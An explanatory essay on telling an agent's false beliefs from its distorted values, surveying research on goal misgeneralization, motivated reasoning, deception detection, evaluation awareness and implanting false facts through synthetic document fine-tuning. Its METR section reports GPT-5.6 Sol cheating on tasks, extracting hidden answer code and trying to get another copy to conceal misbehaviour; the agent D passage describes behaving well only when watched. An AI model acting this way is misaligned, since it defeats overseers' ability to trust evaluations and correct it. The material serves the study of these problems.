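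The lower cost separates the two agents only because C's weighting is less extreme. B would also test its brakes if the cost fell below 1. The difference doesn't show that C has another kind of fault, because only the ratio of harm to cost matters in this decision, and counting the harm at a tenth has the same effect as counting the cost ten times over. To find out which quantity B misjudges, the designer has to add something else that both agents value correctly. Suppose the robot can prevent an otherwise certain accident by crushing a crate worth 30 units. C would crush the crate, since it counts the accident as 100. B would save the crate and let the accident happen.

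Agent A may also be hard to identify. The previous section described an agent that cannot represent a risk above 10%. If A cannot represent a risk above 1%, evidence will not raise its estimate past that, and it will look like B. We can still distinguish them with a bet in which the agent gains 1 unit of battery charge if an unchecked trip ends safely and loses 20 if it doesn't. A expects to gain 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 and accepts. B knows the true risk is 10%, so it expects to lose 1.1 (0.9 − 2) and declines.

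### Whether agent C has made a trade-off

C's behaviour alone does not show whether its weighting is a reasonable trade-off or a rejected value, because that depends on the designer. Perhaps the figure of 2 covers only the robot's own time and electricity, and each test also stops a production line, which costs another 10. The true cost would then be 12, and C would be right to skip the test. If the designer confirms that 2 is the full cost, C loses 8 units on average whenever it skips. Bounded optimality does not justify skipping in that case, because the standard uses the designer's utility function, not the agent's.

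The weighting may also have a harmless explanation. During training, engineers can penalize an agent for using computation so that it doesn't waste any. Suppose they set the penalty when the robot's computer was six times slower, and nobody changed it after the computer was upgraded. C's weighting would then be an outdated trade-off, and the engineers could correct it by changing one number.

The designer can check this explanation by offering C another use for its time, such as a route search that uses 2 units of resources and saves 5. If C counts all computation at six times the true amount, it will refuse the search, because 12 is more than 5. If it runs the search, it is inflating the count only for safety tests. A slow computer would not explain that, so the designer would have good reason to suspect that C has rejected a value.

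### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

All these tests assume that the agents compare costs with expected harm. Nobody examining a real agent can take that for granted, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on it. They were writing about machines that try to work out what people want by watching them, but their argument also applies to artificial agents. It uses three terms:

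- A policy, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives a number for how much the agent wants to take each action in each situation.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's reasoning, good and bad, so it also has to account for any false beliefs.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain an agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. We can therefore say that the robot wants most of all to test its brakes, if we also say that it plans so badly that it never does. Watching the robot in more situations would not rule this out, because the theorem holds even if we know what it would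 do in every situation.

Scientists who have too many explanations usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then described three "degenerate" explanations, which fit any behaviour at all:

1. The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
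2. The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always takes the action it wants most.
3. The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always takes the action it wants least.

In any reasonable programming language, each of the three degenerate explanations is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation possible. A program for any explanation, including the simplest, needs very little extra code to produce the policy, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate explanations.

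A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R produces the same policy as p applied to R. An agent that pursues safety well therefore behaves identically to one that pursues danger but always does the reverse of what would achieve it, and their descriptions differ by little more than two minus signs. Guessing the wrong goal can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy we choose on behalf of someone whose goals are unknown, there are goals for which we lose at least half the maximum possible loss.

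They also argued, but did not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. Part of their case is that human biases are hard to specify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such details. They added that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

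### Replies to the theorem

One critic replied that the sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. The critic also thought the same reasoning would wrongly count against using simplicity in physics. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet physicists still expect simplicity to help them find the real laws. One of the paper's two authors answered that it takes only two bits of information to rule out the degenerate explanations, but that others almost as bad would take their place, and that excluding those too would mean specifying the right explanation by hand.

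The critic has a good case against the unproved claim, but the result about opposite goals does not depend on that claim. The result's importance depends on what the examiner wants to do. Engineers often write programs that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and this change of sign does not affect what the program does today. The sign would matter to someone who planned to improve the agent's reasoning, because better reasoning in pursuit of opposite goals would produce opposite behaviour.

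The theorem is also only about behaviour, but engineers can look inside an artificial agent. If they find that the robot multiplies 0.01 by 100 before each trip, they have good evidence that it is agent A, because an agent that follows a fixed rule doesn't do that calculation.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring goals from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They thought people can judge one another because they share many of these assumptions. They also considered restricting the possible planners by explaining biases as good uses of limited computation, as resource-rational analysis does, but expected this to be extremely difficult in practice.

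### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a trained agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers rewarded their agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

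The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing something else. They distinguished this from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck. The scoring rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, so it was not at fault. During training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

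We could also describe the agent as wanting the coin and falsely believing that it is always at the end of the level. One experiment is relevant to this description. The agent's neural network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor moved the character straight through it in all 114 cases where the character got that far, leaving the place where the critic's estimates were highest.

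This is evidence against the simple explanation that the agent was looking for a coin beside the wall, because such an agent would have stopped there or gone back. The agent could still have believed that the coin is always further to the right, but it would then also have to be unable to recognise the coins it passed. The critic's expectation and the actor's behaviour were too inconsistent with each other for either "the agent's belief" or "the agent's goal" to describe the whole system.

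Learned goals can save effort in the same way as false beliefs. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already had. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when they were trained to pursue a substitute, so a substitute goal can be a sensible trade-off until conditions change.

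Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same success with a different kind of agent, which trained on the original levels and then kept learning in the changed ones without reward information. That result complicates the test with evidence, because new experience may change what a learning agent pursues as well as what it believes.

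In some cases, an agent's choice is neither right nor wrong until the designer specifies the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designer cared about colour, the agent had learned the right goal.

### Measuring beliefs and thresholds separately

Two numbers can describe each of agents A, B and C: the probability it assigns to an accident, and the lowest probability at which it would run the test. The second number, called a decision threshold, equals the burden of the test divided by the harm of an accident, as the agent weighs them.

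| | Believed chance of an accident | Threshold for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 10% | 2% |
| Agent A | 1% | 2% |
| Agent B | 10% | 20% |
| Agent C | 10% | 12% |

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) developed a way to estimate both numbers for a language model. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case. In three they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision.

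For twelve of the decisions, the researchers stated the stakes explicitly in three ways. For example, they might tell the model to act if the probability was above 10%, or that a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would gain 9 points or lose 1. An agent that maximises its average score should act at the same probability in all three versions.

They then assumed that one hidden number, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. Their formula for a decision is

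log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of the belief,

where the log-odds of a probability x are the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and b is positive. The threshold is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, so its log-odds are −a/b. If a = 4.4 and b = 2, for instance, they are −2.2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 10%.

The method worked well for the most capable models. When the researchers inferred a belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, their predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Asking the model for a probability once gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all its other answers. Weaker models were less predictable, and their thresholds depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet. An examiner who tested such a model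 with a single prompt might mistake an effect of the wording for a value.

Beliefs also varied between runs. In two models tested for this, about half the variation in the stated probability for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model had begun. An examiner should therefore measure the belief and the decision in the same run where possible.

Smolin and Wilder mostly stated the costs in the prompt, so their thresholds show how well a model follows a weighting it has been given. An examiner would have to leave the costs out to find the model's own weighting. The method also measures thresholds in terms of the probabilities that the model reports. Suppose agent B always reports a tenth of the risk it expects. It would report a 10% risk as 1%, and its threshold of 20% would appear as 2%. The method then couldn't distinguish B from A.

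### Reasoning towards a chosen answer

Such misreporting need not be a deliberate lie. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) borrow the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology for reasoning towards an outcome the reasoner already wants, which emphasises the reasons for it and downplays the reasons against it. They used reinforcement learning to produce motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B, a small language model.

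In one of their experiments, the model advised people whether to choose a safe option or a risky one. The researchers rewarded one version for recommending safety and another for recommending risk. They then gave each version written principles favoring the opposite choice. As training went on, both versions increasingly ignored the principles and distorted them to support what they had learned to recommend. In a separate experiment with harmful requests, a model justified writing a racist essay on the grounds that it would make people angry and so help combat racism.

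A larger model graded the reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). One of the researchers graded 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those grades were within a point of the model's. In the main tests, however, the researchers prompted the tested model to give its preferred answer before it considered the principles, which invites justification after the fact. Howe and Carroll also tried prompts without this feature and usually found the same trend, though it was less smooth. They also found that reading the reasoning could lead a small monitoring model to approve an answer it had correctly rejected when shown the answer alone.

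The cause may be both a belief and a value, because motivated reasoning can lead an agent to believe what suits its preferences. If the robot's controller puts the risk at 1% because it prefers to avoid the test, evidence about accidents may only lead it to find another excuse. The designer could instead remove any penalty for running the test and ask for the risk again. If the controller now answers 10%, its preference was probably distorting the estimate, but if it still answers 1%, it is more likely to be mistaken about the risk.

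### Looking inside for the motive

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used a similar comparison to look for motivated reasoning inside three small models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If a model gave B only when it saw the hint, they classed its reasoning as motivated. If it gave B both times, they classed the reasoning as "aligned", meaning that it merely agreed with the hint. They then trained probes on the models' internal states to tell the two kinds of case apart, using only cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint.

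Probes that read the model's internal state after it had finished reasoning identified motivated cases better than GPT-5 nano, which read the whole written argument. Probes used before the model had written anything ranked a motivated case above an unmotivated one 65–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for choosing which answers to inspect, but too unreliable to settle an individual case.

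The label "motivated" also covers two different causes. A model may follow an expert's hint because it wants to please, or because an expert's opinion is good evidence. The models resisted hints most often on algebra, where they could work out the answer, and followed them more on common-sense questions, as one would expect if they treated the hint as evidence. But the most effective hint was an answer the researchers had inserted as the model's own earlier reply, which is much weaker evidence than an expert's view. The prompt then asked the model to explain its reasoning, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. A probe trained on these labels detects that the hint changed the answer, but it cannot show whether the model's belief changed too.

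Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem affects most attempts to detect deception. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers must make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and there may be no fact that settles those claims for current models. They show that a prompt meant to make a model lie sometimes seems to change what it believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

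Smith and colleagues also describe behaviour that needs neither a relevant belief nor a goal. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest observing what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit. An agent may likewise skip a safety test because it learned in training to do so after certain cues, without estimating the risk. That agent would fit the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, and the designer would have to retrain the habit.

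Some researchers therefore try to establish only what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes although it believes they are false. One of its reasons for attributing a belief to a model is that the model has learned to predict text that it could not predict well without learning the fact in question. Suppose the robot's controller learned to predict the factory's accident records accurately, and could only have done so by learning that one unchecked trip in ten ends in an accident. If it now reports a risk of 1%, the report is probably a knowing falsehood, so agent B describes the controller better than agent A does. We still would not know why the controller misreports the risk.

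A model sometimes states its motive in its written reasoning, but the lack of a stated motive is little evidence that the model had none. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between language models that traded with one another. About 65% of the emails it classed as misaligned contained false claims that could be checked. Reasoning was available for 218 of the flagged cases, and it explicitly confirmed a bad intention in only 33 (15%), mostly in cases of collusion. The other 185 may include honest confusion as well as intentions that the models did not write down. The agents had tools for checking the relevant facts, so an examiner could also separate the false claims that an agent made after checking from those it made without checking.

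### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The distinction between misunderstanding a task and pursuing the wrong goal can greatly affect a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

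| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a job as instructed has reason to prefer the lowest figure. The highest figure shows how often the model can produce a passing result by any means. Discarding the attempts, which may look neutral, left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

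The scores do not show why the model cheated. It may have believed that the exploits were allowed, or it may have known the rules and cared more about passing. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. If a clear prohibition stopped the cheating, that would fit a false belief about the rules, but it would also fit a model that obeys only explicit prohibitions. Attempts at concealment are better evidence, since an agent that thinks it is doing nothing wrong has little reason to hide anything. OpenAI told METR about separate incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

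### When the agent recognises the test

Any test that changes the agent's situation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Smith and colleagues warn that a capable agent could appear helpful during testing and behave differently once in use.

This could mislead the robot's designer. Suppose an agent D has B's accurate belief and B's low weighting of harm, but also counts getting caught as a loss of 15 units. If D thinks there is a chance q that someone is watching, it expects to lose 1 + 15q units by skipping the brake test and 2 by doing it, so it tests whenever q is above about 7%. On an ordinary day it puts q at 1% and skips the test. Then the designer sends it a folder of accident statistics. D learns nothing new about accidents, but it finds the folder suspicious and raises q to 20%. Skipping the test now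 has an expected loss of 4 units, so D tests its brakes. The designer sees that the agent changed its behaviour after receiving evidence, and wrongly concludes that it was agent A.

The designer could reveal the mistake with a control, by sending a similar folder about something irrelevant, such as the canteen's opening hours. Agent A would still skip the brake test, while D might start doing it again. The designer could also compare the robot's behaviour during the trial with its records from ordinary days before and after. Neither method is reliable against an agent that can tell a control from a real test, or that assumes someone is watching throughout the investigation.

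Better behaviour after a repair is therefore ambiguous too. METR was somewhat reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous ones. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing a finished model before release cannot rule this out, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

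## When a designer may install a false belief on purpose

Agent D tests its brakes only when it suspects that somebody is watching, so it would reveal this habit if it were sure that nobody was. Its designer could therefore try to make it falsely believe that the factory's cameras are off. This belief would not be a bug, because the designer wanted it. It would not save any computation, and would be useful only because it is false.

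If false beliefs like this can work, a false belief is not always a defect. But a designer who installs one still has to explain why a true belief would not have worked, and what protects the people who rely on the agent.

### Misbelief as a design feature

McKay and Dennett looked for misbeliefs that are themselves design features. They began with artefacts and set three conditions:

1. The designer deliberately aimed at this feature, so it is neither a mistake nor a by-product.
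2. From some point of view, the artefact seems faulty or limited because it gives its user false information.
3. The false information itself benefits the user.

The car mirror that makes objects look farther away comes close to meeting the three conditions, but the distortion helps nobody and is an unavoidable by-product of the wide view its designers wanted. McKay and Dennett then imagined an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast during the night and corrects itself later in the day. Its owner gets up at 6:50 thinking it is 7:00, so she has ten extra minutes to get ready. This clock meets all three conditions until she discovers the trick and starts subtracting ten minutes.

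They set similar conditions for human beliefs. The misbelief must have been useful systematically in our evolutionary past, not just by luck. It must be a real belief, not a cautious policy like the smoke alarm's. It must also be useful in itself, not a by-product of a useful way of forming beliefs.

McKay and Dennett asked whether minds have anything like a shear pin, a cheap part that snaps when a machine is overloaded and so protects the expensive parts. A mental shear pin would be a part of the belief-forming system that gave way under extreme distress and let in a comforting false belief. This was one of several candidates they surveyed, and they concluded that only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable views of oneself, one's children or one's future, met their conditions.

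### Doubts about positive illusions

Some commentators on the article doubted that the illusions are false. Most drivers think they are better than average, and most of them may be right. If nine drivers have no accidents in a year and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident, so nine of the ten are better than average. In their reply, *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett accepted this point about driving but argued that people also overrate themselves on symmetrically distributed traits, where only half of them can be above average.

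Other commentators doubted that the illusions are beliefs. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggested that they may be acceptances, as when a tennis player plays as if she will win without believing it. Owen Flanagan, another commentator, saw nothing wrong with a player believing that she can win. McKay and Dennett answered that if both players believe they will win, one of them has a misbelief, though possibly a reasonable one.

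Millikan made a different objection, that an error can be common and useful without being common because it is useful. McKay and Dennett agreed that the causal link needs separate evidence, and noted that some of the necessary tests would be impractical.

The question most relevant to engineers is why a mind would deceive itself when it could keep an accurate belief and act more boldly or cautiously. McKay and Dennett said that researchers can't settle this until they know how much of the brain's resources each method uses. The designer of an artificial agent can often compare the two methods directly. If changing a decision threshold would produce the same behaviour, the designer has little reason to install a false belief.

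### Optimistic starting values

Reinforcement learning has a well-known example of a useful false belief. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between option A, which always gives a reward of 0.4, and option B, which always gives 0.6. It keeps an estimate of each option's reward and picks the option with the higher estimate, or A if the estimates are equal. After each choice, it moves its estimate for that option halfway to the reward it received.

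An agent that starts with estimates of 0 tries A first, and its estimate for A rises to 0.2. This is higher than its estimate for B, so it chooses A again. Its estimate for A approaches 0.4, and it never tries B.

Now suppose both estimates start at 1, which is more than either option pays.

| Choice | Option chosen | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | 1.00 |
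| 2 | B | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | A | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 | B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 6 | B | 0.55 | 0.625 |

From here on the agent always chooses B, because its estimate for B approaches 0.6 from above and never falls below its estimate for A. Over 100 choices, it earns 98 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 59.6, while the agent that started at 0 earns 40. Each reward that falls short of the agent's estimate moves that estimate closer to the true value, which corrects most of the false belief. The estimate for A stays too high, at 0.55, but no longer affects any choice.

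The method depends on the designer knowing roughly how large the payoffs are. If the options paid 40 and 60 instead, a starting value of 1 would be pessimistic, and the agent would stay with A. The optimism also fades, so if A's payoff rose to 0.9 after the agent had settled on B, the agent would never find out. Optimism is dangerous when one of the options can destroy the agent, since the agent has to try an option to learn that it is bad.

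A rule to try each option once would achieve the same result here without a false belief. The case for optimism is stronger when there are too many options to list, or when reaching an untried one takes many steps. The agent then heads for unfamiliar places because its estimates for them are high, so it needs no separate plan for exploring.

### An agent that thinks it cannot influence anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a false assumption that lasts much longer. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Under ordinary causal decision theory, an agent uses a diagram of causes and effects to pick the action with the best effects. An LCDT agent uses the same diagram but first cuts the last link in every chain that leads from its action to another decision, including its own future decisions. It then chooses as if its action could not change any of those decisions.

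The authors wanted to prevent deception without having to define or detect it. An agent that deceives people usually does so to change what they do, and an LCDT agent does not expect its actions to have that effect. In one of their test problems, an agent does not know whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its actions, or in use. Misbehaving in training earns 1 point and ends the run, while misbehaving in use earns 4 points. An ordinary agent therefore has a reason to behave well until it is in use. An LCDT agent does not expect good behaviour to affect the overseer, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting and always misbehaves. The authors consider this the right result because developers can catch the fault during training.

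The agent may not believe the falsehood. Its attitude is closer to acceptance, because it can keep an accurate world-model in which its actions influence people, and it cuts those links only when it makes a decision.

The assumption makes the agent much less useful. It cannot even ask someone to open a door, because it expects the request to make no difference. The paper suggests using it to simulate other decision-makers instead, for example to predict what a well-informed human adviser would say.

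One reader objected to the proposal by imagining an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a man's kite. The agent has to assume that burning the kite will not affect what the man does, so it may predict that he will go on flying a kite that no longer exists. Another reader thought that the agent could still score this action, perhaps by picturing the man miming with an invisible kite, but that decisions based on such a picture might be ineffective or dangerous. A defender of LCDT accepted that such predictions are incoherent, but argued that the incoherence appears only when the agent is making a decision and does not stop the agent from learning.

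The agent might also delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will make the same decisions either way. The defender replied that the agent would do this openly in training, where developers could correct it, and that LCDT is only meant to produce an agent that never deceives. This is a fair reply about deception, but developers would still have to find and fix every other kind of harm the agent is willing to do.

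A third objection is that people care about more than their decisions. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will press button A, and swaps the wires so that A does what B used to do. It has changed the result of her decision without influencing the decision. One author replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap. The reader who raised the objection agreed, but added that the agent would have no reason to reveal it either.

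"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" identifies what may be the proposal's most serious weakness. LCDT works only if the agent's world-model labels every decision-maker as an agent. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of them labelled as an agent, LCDT cuts no links and the agent may deceive her. The false assumption therefore applies only where the labels do, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee the labels.

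### Implanting false facts in language models

Researchers can also train a false belief into a language model. They might do this to make it believe that a test is real, as with agent D, or to replace its knowledge of something dangerous with plausible falsehoods. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers describe a world in which the belief is true, use a language model to write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and train the target model on them.

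Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe such facts, using a version of the method based on earlier work by Rowan Wang and others. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact they used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They measured depth in three ways:

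- Generality: does the model use the fact in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- Robustness: does the belief survive challenges and further reasoning?
- Internal representation: do the model's internal states represent the fact in the way they represent things it knows to be true?

Stating the false claim in a persuasive prompt changed the model's answers, but the model gave up the apparent belief when challenged. Training on documents worked much better. Telling the trained models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles reduced belief only slightly. When a second model argued against the false claim over four turns, the trained models often argued back.

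The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square) used the false law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This result fits the argument in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. Saying simply that the model did or did not believe the false law would therefore be misleading.

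The evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Standard probes classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell truth from falsehood. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented events dated after the model's original training data ended. When a probe detects a false claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe might pick up on that. Slocum and colleagues call the method a "partial success".

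In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid retraining a model for every new falsehood. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, placing each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its document. They then put new false facts there and tested whether the model treated them as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. The belief held up less well under challenge than one implanted by separate training.

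They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which improved some of its results. But they acknowledge that this may have taught it only not to mention where the fact came from. When they tried to change whether small models thought they were being tested, their method did not clearly do better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt, so the designer of agent D could not yet rely on it.

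### Whether one falsehood spreads

A common objection to installing a false belief is that it will spread to the agent's other beliefs. Suppose a designer makes an agent falsely believe that cakes bake at 450°F. If the agent reasons consistently, it must also conclude that bakeries use more electricity, ovens wear out sooner and cooks need thicker gloves, or else notice that something is wrong.

Slocum and colleagues count some of this spread as success. They report that false beliefs about gravity affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. That result is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the model really believes the false law, but it is a problem for a designer who wants the falsehood to have limited scope.

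*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measures the spread in two Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The experiment used probes to estimate the probability each model assigned to the implanted fact and to 20 related statements. For example, if astronomers have discovered a new dwarf planet, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula. The table shows the average change in probability.

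| Implanted falsehood | Smaller model: the fact itself | Smaller model: related statements | Larger model: the fact itself | Larger model: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

Neither model reliably changed the beliefs it should have changed while leaving the rest alone. In the smaller model, the falsehood spread to related statements every time, but unrelated beliefs changed as well. The larger model kept unrelated beliefs more stable, but for two of the three falsehoods it adopted the new belief and hardly changed related ones.

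The experiment also tested whether the training blurred the models' general distinction between truth and falsehood. In the larger model, the probe's average probability was 0.88 higher for plainly true statements than for plainly false ones before this training. The gap fell to 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67 after training on the three falsehoods. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Since a change of subject can have a similar effect, the false content may not be what reduced the gap.

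Sutradhar and Roger found related damage when they asked models whether things were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River. The model trained on many facts, each stated in the prompt, kept most of this ability.

Beliefs about values and conduct can have wider effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further from the original topics but still affected results on a test of gender bias. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary results showing that training on documents about a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring could make the model do this more or less often, even though the documents contained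 no demonstrations. A designer who implants a false description of an agent may therefore change how the agent behaves as well as what it believes about itself.

The training can also have side effects unrelated to the false fact. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic documents. One of their models failed to end its answers properly 2–10% of the time and trailed off into gibberish. Their models also often learned a fact but did not use it in the intended tests, which is the opposite of the spreading problem. To make the models use the fact, Højmark and Scheurer removed a marker from the documents and sometimes left out the ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues had included both to keep the implanted fact out of unrelated conversations, so these changes gave up some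 control over where the belief appeared.

### What the designer has to show

An agent that holds a false belief because its designer wanted it to is working as intended, so its limitation is forgivable by the warranty standard. But this does not protect a user who doesn't know about the belief. To justify installing the belief, the designer should be able to show that its scope is limited, that it can be corrected, and that the people who rely on the agent know about it.

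Suppose a developer replaces a chatbot's knowledge of how to make a certain poison with a false recipe. The developer might prefer this to training the chatbot to refuse, because anyone who found a way around the refusal could still get the real recipe. To show that the change doesn't affect other knowledge, the developer has to test the chatbot on questions that doctors and safety officers might ask, such as how to treat the poisoning or store the ingredients, and compare its answers with those of the unaltered model. The test has to be large, because the false recipe might corrupt only a few of these answers.

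The agent with optimistic estimates is easy to correct, since experience does most of the correcting. An implanted fact is much harder to correct, because a belief that survives argument also survives a user's attempts to correct it. The developer should therefore keep the unaltered weights and a record of every implanted falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger's method allows a simpler remedy, removing the fact from the prompt, but this works only if the training was gentle enough. They tried three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). At the lowest, the model did not believe the falsehood once it was removed from the prompt, but at the two higher rates, training made the model more likely to believe it even after it was removed.

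A designer can disclose a false belief to the people who rely on it when a different agent holds it. The factory's managers can know that the cameras are on while agent D believes they are off. But the person misled by the alarm clock is also the one it is meant to help, so telling her would remove the benefit. The poison recipe allows partial disclosure. The developer cannot publish the falsehood without warning the people it is meant to stop, but it can announce that the chatbot's answers on this subject are deliberately unreliable. Sutradhar and Roger avoid the difficulty by presenting their method as a research tool, not as a technique for deployed models.

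A designer may need to disclose even a harmless false belief if people also use the agent's estimates for something else. The optimistic agent initially estimates that its next choice will earn 1, although the best option pays 0.6. This overestimate helps it explore, but a manager who copied the figure into a budget would expect two-thirds more income than the agent could earn.
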